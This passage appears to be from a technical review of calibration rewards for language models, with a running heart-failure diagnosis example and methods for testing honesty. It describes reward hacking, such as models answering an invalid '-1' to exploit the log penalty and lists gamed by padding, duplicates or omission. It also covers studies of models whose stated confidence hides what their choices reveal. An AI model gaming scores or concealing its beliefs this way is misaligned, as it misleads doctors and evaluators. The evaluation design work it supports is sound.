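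### Why the log score can reward wrong answers

The log score is strictly proper too, but replacing the Brier penalty with it can make the model choose bad answers. An honest model's expected reward becomes

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For heart failure at 0.60, the expected total reward is −0.07. If the model instead names a condition that the patient certainly doesn't have, with a confidence of 0, it receives no reward for a right answer but also no penalty, so its total is 0. An answer that is certain to be wrong therefore scores higher whenever the best honest answer has a probability below about 0.65.

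Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer "−1" with a confidence of 0. With the Brier penalty, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the log penalty, it answered "−1" almost every time and had a perfect ECE of 0.00 but zero accuracy.

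The same thing happened when Damani and colleagues removed the reward for right answers and trained on the Brier penalty alone. But on HotpotQA, the version with the log penalty did not collapse, and reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07. The incentive to give wrong answers exists in theory, but a model may not learn to exploit it during training, particularly when it can answer many questions with confidence.

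The model can exploit the reward only because it chooses its own answer. If a hospital asks about a fixed list of conditions, the model can't switch to an easier hypothesis. The reward can then be the negative of the Brier or log penalty for each condition, and the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting its honest marginal probabilities. Damani and colleagues tested something similar by rewarding only the confidence and the reasoning about it, without changing how the model answered. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08.

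### Rewarding a list of answers

RLCR gives a confidence for one answer, whereas an advisor needs several. Puri and colleagues therefore extended it to lists of K different answers in their Multi-Answer RL. If zᵢ is 1 when answer i is right and qᵢ is its stated confidence,

reward = Σ zᵢ − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − zᵢ)².

The first term counts the right answers and the second is the average Brier penalty. Repeating an answer brings the whole reward to zero.

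They trained Qwen3-8B with K = 3 on 25,000 simulated patients from DDXPlus, where "right" means that a rule-based system considered the disease plausible. One sample patient, a 61-year-old man, was coughing up blood and had chest pain and a fever. The model listed a blood clot in the lung at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The reference list had nine diseases, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not the clot. The reward was therefore

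2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 1.58.

If the model had given pneumonia and tuberculosis 0.90 each, the reward would have been 1.93.

Puri and colleagues also trained models on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and on a version of HotpotQA that lacked one or both of the needed paragraphs. They compared models that gave one answer with models that gave three, with and without the Brier penalty:

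| | DDXPlus | Modified HotpotQA | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ECE for the top answer** | | | |
| One answer, no Brier penalty | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, no Brier penalty | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| **Set-level ECE** | | | |
| Three answers, no Brier penalty | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
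| Three answers, with Brier penalty | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

The penalty improved all of these figures, some only slightly. The set-level results for DDXPlus and programming also depend on the assumption that answers are right or wrong independently of one another.

Writing three diagnoses in one response took 510 tokens on average, compared with 1,378 for three separate responses from the single-answer model. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model, so the single-answer model is better for users who want only the most plausible diagnosis.

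### Which hypotheses the reward selects

If the model reports each marginal pᵢ honestly, the expected reward for its list is

Σ [(1 − 1/K) pᵢ + pᵢ²/K].

Each term rises with pᵢ, so the best list contains the K hypotheses with the highest marginal probabilities. The formula doesn't include how often the hypotheses occur together. Wydmuch and colleagues derive the same best list for precision at k, which measures how many of the top k labels are right.

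Consider another patient, with a 0.50 chance of pneumonia, a 0.40 chance of bacterial pneumonia and a 0.30 chance of a blood clot in the lung. Suppose that this patient can't have both pneumonia and a clot. With room for two hypotheses, the model could list:

| List | Expected reward | Chance that at least one is true |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia | 0.655 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia, blood clot | 0.570 | 0.80 |

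The first list earns a higher reward, even though "pneumonia" already covers every patient with bacterial pneumonia. The rule against repeated answers doesn't prevent this, because the two names are different. Closely linked conditions, such as heart failure and pneumonia, can displace a third condition from the list in the same way.

When exactly one hypothesis is true, this problem does not arise. The chance that a list contains the true hypothesis is the sum of the listed hypotheses' marginal probabilities, so choosing those with the highest marginals also gives the list the best chance of containing it. Puri and colleagues note that, for questions with one right answer, counting the right answers in a list is the same as rewarding the list for containing that answer.

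Developers who want broad coverage could apply the RLCR reward to the statement "at least one of these is true". The model would report one confidence for the whole list, and its expected reward would be the square of the probability that the statement is true, which is 0.25 for the first list and 0.64 for the second. The better choice depends on what the list is for. A doctor deciding which conditions to treat would want the hypotheses with the highest marginal probabilities, while a doctor worried about missing the cause altogether would care more about coverage.

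### The habit of adding up to 1

On the modified HotpotQA questions, the three-answer model had an ECE of 0.31 for its top answer, much worse than the single-answer model's 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the three-answer model strongly tended to make its confidences add up to 1. Each question had one right answer, but fewer than 30% of its lists contained that answer, so the confidences should usually have totalled much less.

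The tendency was probably not absolute. About 27% of the lists contained the right answer and the set-level ECE was 0.44, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its confidences added up to about 0.71 on average. For these questions, any response with a total above 1 also lost its reward for correct formatting, so training discouraged totals above 1 but did not similarly discourage totals that were too low or exactly 1.

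Puri and colleagues put no such limit on the total confidence for DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can be right. Yet in both of the sample responses they print for it, the confidences add up to exactly 1. This may have done little harm, because they report an average of 0.77 correct answers on DDXPlus. If that is the number per list, as the column heading indicates, a total of 1 is fairly close to it. Good calibration on DDXPlus therefore doesn't show that the model would give suitable totals for patients with two or three conditions.

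In principle, the Brier penalty should remove the habit, since honest confidences earn a higher reward. Puri and colleagues suggest that the habit persists because the model didn't explore enough during training. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model sometimes produces, so a model that rarely writes confidences with other totals has little chance to learn that they earn a higher reward.

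The incentive can also be very weak. Suppose a model lists heart failure and pneumonia for the breathless patient. The table shows the average Brier penalty for honest marginals and for the best pair that adds up to 1:

| What the patient has | Probability | Penalty for 0.60 and 0.50 | Penalty for 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.40 | 0.2050 | 0.2525 |
| Heart failure only | 0.20 | 0.2050 | 0.2025 |
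| Pneumonia only | 0.10 | 0.3050 | 0.3025 |
| Neither | 0.30 | 0.3050 | 0.2525 |
| Expected penalty | | 0.2450 | 0.2475 |

Honest probabilities score only 0.0025 better on average than the pair that adds up to 1, and that pair does better in three of the four cases. A right answer is worth 1, so training will mostly affect which conditions the model lists. If two causes each had a probability of 0.90, honest probabilities would score 0.16 better, and training should more easily correct the habit of making probabilities add up to 1. Cases with many true hypotheses, and cases with none, would therefore be especially useful for training.

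Asking about each condition in a separate response might avoid the habit, because the model would have no other confidences to add up. It would use more tokens, and the model could be overconfident in each answer, as models often are when they judge claims one at a time. A Brier reward for each response would penalise that overconfidence. Puri and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

### Other rewards from 2026

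*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that a reward must meet to encourage both honest confidence and right answers. The reward is f(c) for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one, where f and g can be any functions.

As the stated confidence c rises, the reward for a right answer, f, must rise and the reward for a wrong answer, g, must fall in the ratio (1 − c) to c. At a confidence of 0.60, for example, f must rise by 0.4 for every 0.6 that g falls. If a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.60, slightly raising its stated confidence then brings an expected gain of 0.60 × 0.4 and an expected loss of 0.40 × 0.6. These are equal, so the model has no incentive to change its stated confidence.

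The second condition is that, at a confidence near 0, the reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong one. RLCR meets this condition because both rewards are 0. If developers doubled the Brier penalty, the reward there would be −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model that was unlikely to be right would score higher by deliberately answering wrong. The log penalty fails for the same reason. Damani and colleagues had not observed models exploiting such rewards, but Tan and colleagues report that models did so on some practical datasets.

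The "Brier-log hybrid" is one reward that meets both conditions. It gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, which is the earthquake score described earlier with a wrong answer in place of an earthquake. For a belief of 0.60, reporting 0.80 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while reporting 0.40 lowers it by 0.038. The larger penalty for overstating confidence suits a model that tends to be overconfident in its answers. The reward is less suitable for a list of dangerous conditions, because a model that gives a blood clot a probability close to 0 loses little if the patient has one.

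In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) have the model state a second confidence within its reasoning and add another penalty to the RLCR reward. If the answer is right, the penalty is proportional to the squared difference between the two confidences. If the answer is wrong, the penalty is proportional to the square of the confidence stated in the reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen3-8B trained this way had an ECE of 0.17, compared with 0.22 under RLCR, and slightly higher accuracy (51.6% compared with 51.0%).

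However, this reward is not proper. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a belief of p earns the most by reporting a confidence of p / [1 + p(1 − p)] in its answer and p times that in its reasoning. For a belief of 0.60, the answer confidence is 0.48. As with focal loss, the improvement may come partly from lowering an overconfident model's confidence, so a model that was already well calibrated could become underconfident.

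The table compares these rewards for a single answer:

| Reward | Best confidence for a belief of 0.60 | When a surely wrong answer earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Any | Never |
| RLCR | 0.60 | Never |
| RLCR with the Brier penalty doubled | 0.60 | If the best answer has a chance below 0.50 |
| Right answers minus the log penalty | 0.60 | If the best answer has a chance below 0.65 |
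| Brier-log hybrid | 0.60 | Never |
| RL-ARC with weights of 1 | 0.48 | Never |

Developers could apply any of these to a list by adding up the rewards for its entries. For RLCR and the Brier-log hybrid, the best list would again contain the hypotheses with the highest marginal probabilities.

*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) instead trains a model to rank its answers by how likely they are to be right, so that a user can have it answer only the questions it is surest about and pass the others to a person. The method, CARE, pools 384 responses to different questions and finds the confidence threshold that accepts as many answers as possible while keeping the share of errors within a limit. It rewards right answers above the threshold and wrong answers below it, and the reward grows with their distance from the threshold.

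With errors limited to at most 5%, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 42.4% of mathematics questions using CARE, compared with 0.8% using RLCR. One reason is that RLCR's confidences were nearly all round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9, so they could not separate the best answers from the merely good ones. CARE gives extra rewards for varied numbers.

A model can rank hypotheses well and still report inaccurate probabilities. If the threshold is 0.50 and the model's estimate is 0.60, the threshold reward alone is highest when the model reports a confidence of 1. The full method also includes a Brier reward, but Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that removing it did little harm to the ranking. Using a single threshold for all answers also works poorly for a list of conditions, because a doctor may want to test for a clot at a probability of 0.05 but treat heart failure only at 0.50. CARE's confidence scores would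 need recalibration for each condition before a doctor could use them this way.

### Rewarding coherence and joint forecasts

None of these rewards scores combinations of hypotheses. Rodriguez and Rohrbach compare CARE with several other recent methods, all of which train the model to report its confidence in one answer. Puri and colleagues describe their model's output as a "multivariate Bernoulli distribution", a joint distribution over several yes-or-no events. But the separate probabilities of three events don't determine their joint distribution unless the events are independent.

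Training a model to report accurate confidence can also make its confidences more coherent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 1. On HotpotQA, the totals from the model trained with RLCR clustered around 1. On other datasets they were often higher, but still closer to 1 than the totals from a model rewarded only for right answers. When several hypotheses can be true at once, their probabilities need not add up to 1, so a total near 1 would not be a sign of success.

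Classifiers can learn joint distributions directly. Wydmuch and colleagues mention probabilistic classifier chains, in which each output depends on the labels before it. For the breathless patient, the chain would output the marginal probability of heart failure, then the probability of pneumonia conditional on whether the patient has heart failure (0.67 and 0.25). Training each step with ordinary log loss recovers these probabilities. According to Henning and colleagues, neural classifiers usually have a separate output for each label instead, because modelling the dependencies between labels takes more computation.

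A similar approach could work for language models. Developers could ask for the probabilities of heart failure, pneumonia, "both" and "at least one", and subtract a Brier penalty for each from the model's reward. Honest answers would get the highest expected reward, and training would encourage the model to learn how often the conditions occur together.

They could also add a penalty for contradictions, such as the square of

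P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B) − P(A and B).

Suppose the model reports 0.60 for heart failure, 0.50 for pneumonia and 0.70 for "at least one", but only 0.05 for "both". The first three probabilities imply 0.40 for "both", so the difference is 0.35 and the contradiction penalty is 0.1225. If those three are correct, the error about "both" also raises the expected Brier penalty by 0.1225. However, a single patient's outcome is weak evidence of that error, while the contradiction can be detected before anyone knows the outcome. If the model's beliefs are coherent, an honest report has no contradiction penalty, so adding the penalty doesn't encourage dishonesty. The Brier penalties are still needed because the model could also remove the contradiction by lowering its correct probability for heart failure to 0.25.

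## Testing honesty when the model chooses what to list

A proper score rewards honesty only if the evaluator fixes the list of hypotheses in advance. An advisor that writes its own list can improve its score by changing what it lists, even if every probability is honest. The table gives the expected scores of four lists for the breathless patient. The last column shows how much lower the Brier penalty is than it would be if the advisor forecast each condition's overall frequency, or base rate. The base rates are 43% for heart failure and 35% for pneumonia, as in the Paris study, and 1% for each rare disease.

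| List | Total Brier penalty | Average Brier penalty | Total improvement over base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure 0.60, pneumonia 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.245 | 0.051 |
| The same, plus eight rare diseases at 0.01 | 0.569 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| The same two conditions, with heart failure under three names | 0.970 | 0.243 | 0.109 |
| Heart failure only | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.029 |

Averaging the penalties rewards padding, adding them up rewards omission, and measuring improvement rewards duplicates.

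### Padding

Each rare disease has an expected penalty of only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so adding eight of them lowers the average to 0.057 without giving the doctor any information about this patient. Like the easy negatives described earlier, they can also hide poor calibration. If the advisor overstated the probability of each main condition by 0.20, the pooled ECE would be 0.20 for the short list but only 0.04 for the padded one. Puri and colleagues avoid comparing pooled calibration between models that build their lists differently, because the result depends on the number of distinct answers.

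The simplest remedy is for the evaluator to set the list and require a probability for every entry. But this no longer tests whether the advisor would have thought of the right explanation. Naming a condition may also make the advisor more confident in it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* describes this kind of suggestibility.

If the advisor writes its own list, the evaluator can score the total improvement over base rates. An entry that repeats the base rate then earns nothing. The score is still proper, because the advisor's report can't change the penalty of the base-rate forecast. However, the evaluator needs an accurate base rate for anything the advisor might list. If the evaluator assumes 5% for diseases that affect 1% of patients, each honest entry of 0.01 earns 0.0016, and about 32 of them would earn as much as the forecasts for heart failure and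 pneumonia.

### Near-duplicates

An advisor can also list "heart failure", "cardiac failure" and "congestive heart failure" at 0.60 each. If the patient has heart failure, all three count as correct. The expected reward for this list, using Puri and colleagues' formula for lists of three, is 1.56, compared with 0.97 for a list of heart failure, pneumonia, and a blood clot at 0.05.

Their rule against repeated answers can miss such duplicates. For programming tasks, they count programs as different if the code is structured differently. One of their examples of diverse output contains three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of them use the same method, converting both numbers to text and comparing the lengths, with the steps arranged differently.

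The remedy is to merge entries that must always be true or false together. Xia and colleagues use a language model to group answers with the same meaning, then check whether a model gives the answers in each group the same confidence. An evaluator could do both for a list of diagnoses. But merging requires judgement and can remove useful distinctions. Bacterial pneumonia isn't a duplicate of pneumonia, because it calls for antibiotics, but the two entries are often both correct. The evaluator could keep both and give each half the weight, if they decide this before seeing the outcomes.

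### Omission

Suppose the breathlessness could also be a side effect of a drug the advisor recommended, and the advisor privately gives this a probability of 0.30. Listing it would raise the expected total penalty from 0.490 to 0.700 and lower the average penalty only from 0.245 to 0.233. If the advisor left it out, a calibration check on the listed conditions would not detect the omission.

One remedy is to penalize the advisor for each true hypothesis it leaves out. If the penalty is c and the advisor believes a hypothesis has probability p, its expected penalty is cp for omitting the hypothesis and p(1 − p) for listing it honestly. Listing is better only if p is greater than 1 − c. A penalty of 0.50 would let the advisor leave out the drug, and even a penalty of 0.95 would give it no reason to list a blood clot at 0.05. A penalty of 1, which treats an omission as a forecast of zero, makes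 listing better for every hypothesis the advisor considers possible. However, someone has to find out which unlisted hypotheses were true.

Another remedy is for the evaluator to combine the lists of several advisors and doctors into a common pool, merge duplicates, and ask every advisor about every entry. The pool will include the side effect unless every contributor missed it, which can happen if they share a blind spot. A larger pool also means more outcomes to check.

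The direct questions help the evaluator tell whether the advisor hid a possibility or was unaware of it. If the advisor left the side effect off a list that included diseases at 0.01, but gives it 0.30 when asked, the list was misleading. The question itself may have raised the number, so the evaluator should also ask about decoys, such as conditions the chart already rules out.

### Grading that rewards guessing

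Padding a list is a form of guessing, and common tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up facts partly because graders give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right then has a higher expected score than admitting uncertainty. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday "if you know", it gave three different wrong dates. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

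They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. If the breathless patient's doctor asks for one condition, naming heart failure earns 0.60 points on average without a penalty. With a target of 0.50, the penalty is 1 and the answer earns 0.20. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3 and the answer loses 0.60, so the advisor should say that it doesn't know. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this target, but their formula gives 3.)

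The same rule works for lists. If an evaluator gives a point for each true condition and no penalty for false ones, the highest-scoring list names every condition. With a penalty of 1/19 for each false entry, it is worth listing only conditions with a probability above 0.05, the earlier threshold for testing for a clot. The list shows only whether each probability is above or below the threshold, whereas a proper score uses the probability itself.

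The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not how much of the problem it causes. In the training experiments described earlier, though, rewarding only right answers did make calibration worse on unfamiliar questions.

### Honesty and calibration

A report is honest if it matches what the model believes, and calibrated if it matches the observed frequencies. The earlier advisor could tell patients with an 80% chance of heart failure from those with a 6% chance. If it reported 43% for all of them, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but dishonest. An advisor that sincerely believes and reports 80% for patients of whom only 60% have heart failure is honest but badly calibrated.

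A proper score penalises the advisor that hides what it knows, but it gives the same penalty to one that can't tell the patients apart. Coherence doesn't separate them either. In *JevBench* (2026), a reference that ignored its input scored 89.4 for coherence, higher than all 21 models tested, though its accuracy was no better than chance. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou trained a model to avoid guaranteed betting losses, which improved its coherence more than training on the Brier score did. Such training makes a model's reports more consistent with each other, but not necessarily with the information the model has.

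To test honesty, an evaluator needs other evidence of what the model believes.

### Comparing reports with choices

If the advisor that reports 43% for everyone recommends treatment only for the patients whose risk is 80%, its choices provide information about each patient's risk that is missing from its reports. An evaluator who predicts heart failure from both the report and the choice will have a Brier penalty 56% lower than one who uses the report alone.

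Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They tested four versions of language models on 200 patients in each of four diagnostic tasks, including heart disease and diabetes. In separate sessions, the models gave a probability of disease and chose whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflects all the model's information about the disease, adding the choice should not improve on its prediction of the true diagnosis.

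Knowing the model's choice as well as its reported belief improved prediction in all 16 combinations of model and task, according to a statistical test of dependence. In a second analysis, adding the choice reduced the prediction error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two settings of GPT-5, although many of the individual estimates were compatible with no reduction. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models can "know more than they say". But random variation could have the same effect without any concealment, because two noisy readings of the same belief give more information than one. Passing the test wouldn't prove honesty either, since a sophisticated model could misreport its belief and make choices consistent with the false report.

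Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The responses included probabilities, bets, and decisions with stated penalties. Some should lead to the same choice, such as acting when the probability is above 1/3, accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one, and treating a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm.

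Smolin and Wilder then tested whether one hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict the responses. For the most capable models, predictions based on this number ordered cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. A single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were less consistent and often acted only at a higher probability when the choice was framed as a bet.

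This is good evidence that capable models' stated probabilities are connected to their decisions, but the probabilities and decisions could both reflect something other than the evidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In eight combinations of model and test, confidence on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. For token probabilities, the median difference was only 0.02.

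A model that withheld answers below some confidence level could also produce such a gap. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model answered, but it predicted correctness at close to chance. Agreement between stated confidence and choices may therefore partly reflect a general willingness to commit to an answer.

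### Repeated samples and internal signals

Repeated sampling offers another comparison, but Matta and colleagues point out that it measures belief only if an answer's frequency matches how strongly the model believes it. Their faithfulness tests, part of CoherenceBench, check whether confidence stays the same when a question or answer is reworded without changing its meaning. They asked the Qwen model from their coherence tests about 1,500 facts, each phrased in two ways. Stated confidence differed by an average of 0.025 between the two phrasings, while confidence based on agreement among repeated samples differed by 0.163.

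As in the coherence tests, stated confidence did well only because it was nearly always close to 1. In the usefulness tests, on 1,500 other questions, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.83 for agreement. A faithfulness test is therefore not enough without a usefulness test.

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activations can use them to train a small classifier, called a probe, that predicts whether an answer is right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. The probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Probing also gave a lower ECE than stated confidence on GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

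These gaps don't show that the models hid what they believed. A probe is trained on outcomes, so it also corrects any systematic overconfidence. For the forecasting model, the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right from wrong answers, so ordinary recalibration might have achieved much the same. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes cases where probes were informative and stated confidence was near chance, and attributes them to a failure to read out the internal signal, which need not involve misrepresenting it.

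Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what a model believes. Sarfati and colleagues removed news articles one at a time from the forecasting model's prompts. In 460 cases, the removal moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points. In 23% of those cases, the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. When they inserted a false article, the model adopted its claims without mentioning it on only 2.5% of 489 questions.

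### Whether a model has one belief to report

Honesty tests assume the model has a belief that its report can match. A model that gives heart failure a probability of 0.45 in one run and 0.75 in another may not have a single belief about it. To examine this, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five separate times, then sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written.

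Honesty tests are still meaningful, although this weakens the idea that a model has one fixed belief. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict a model's choices fairly well from probabilities it gave after different reasoning, and better from probabilities it gave after the same reasoning. An evaluator can therefore test a single run by saving the reasoning, then asking for the probability and the choice in two separate continuations. The reasoning shouldn't contain a final number, and neither continuation should see the other's answer, or the model could make the two match. To test the model as a whole, the evaluator can average over many runs.

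### A complete test on the running example

Suppose a hospital tests an advisor on 1,000 patients. Half are like the breathless patient. The other half have a 0.10 chance of both conditions, 0.10 of heart failure only, 0.10 of pneumonia only and 0.70 of neither. Overall, 40% of the patients have heart failure, 35% have pneumonia and 50% have neither. The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the list before the test: heart failure, pneumonia and "none of these". Also fix the criteria for each outcome, the scores to report and the wording of the questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a confidence threshold set with one prompt may not hold with another.
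2. In a separate session, let the advisor write its own list for each patient. Merge duplicates and store the result.
3. Ask for the probability of each entry on the fixed list, presenting it as the user's suggestion. Ask five times in new sessions without mentioning treatments or payoffs, and average the answers, as in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026).
4. Reword the questions for some patients and add decoys. The probabilities should stay the same when only the wording changes, and should be low for the decoys.
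5. In new sessions, offer equivalent choices. At a threshold of 0.50, the advisor should treat heart failure, pay 100 for insurance that pays out 200 if the patient has it, and risk 100 to win 100 on it, all for the same patients. At a threshold of 0.05, the insurance would pay out 2,000.
6. Check for contradictions, for example with the guaranteed profit that Andrews and Sarkar calculate.
7. Have reviewers who haven't seen the probabilities settle every outcome.
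8. Report the total Brier penalty, the improvement over base rates taken from earlier patients, the calibration of each entry, and whether the choices add information. Calculate error bars by resampling whole patients.

The table shows the expected results for four advisors that treat heart failure when they believe its probability is above 0.50. In the higher-risk half, the overconfident advisor believes the probabilities are 0.80 for heart failure, 0.70 for pneumonia and 0.10 for neither. Its probabilities for the other half are correct. The last column shows how much adding the treatment choice to the report reduces the Brier penalty for predicting heart failure.

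| Advisor | ECE for heart failure | Total improvement over base rates | Reduction from adding the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the correct probabilities and reports them | 0 | 0.103 | 0% |
| Knows the correct probabilities but reports base rates | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Knows only the base rates | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Is overconfident and reports what it believes | 0.10 | 0.043 | 0% |

The first three advisors would pass a test of calibration alone. The improvement over base rates identifies the two whose reports are uninformative, and the choices show which of those two has information that its reports leave out. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the best advisor's improvement would be about 0.08 to 0.13, enough to distinguish it from the others.

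The hospital should report omissions from the advisor's own lists separately. Suppose these lists leave out heart failure for 40 of the 400 patients who have it, and the hospital also asks the advisor directly for the probability that each of those 40 has it. If the average answer is 0.05, the advisor probably missed the condition. If the average is 0.60, and the advisor gave the decoys probabilities near zero, its lists left out an explanation that it rated as likely.
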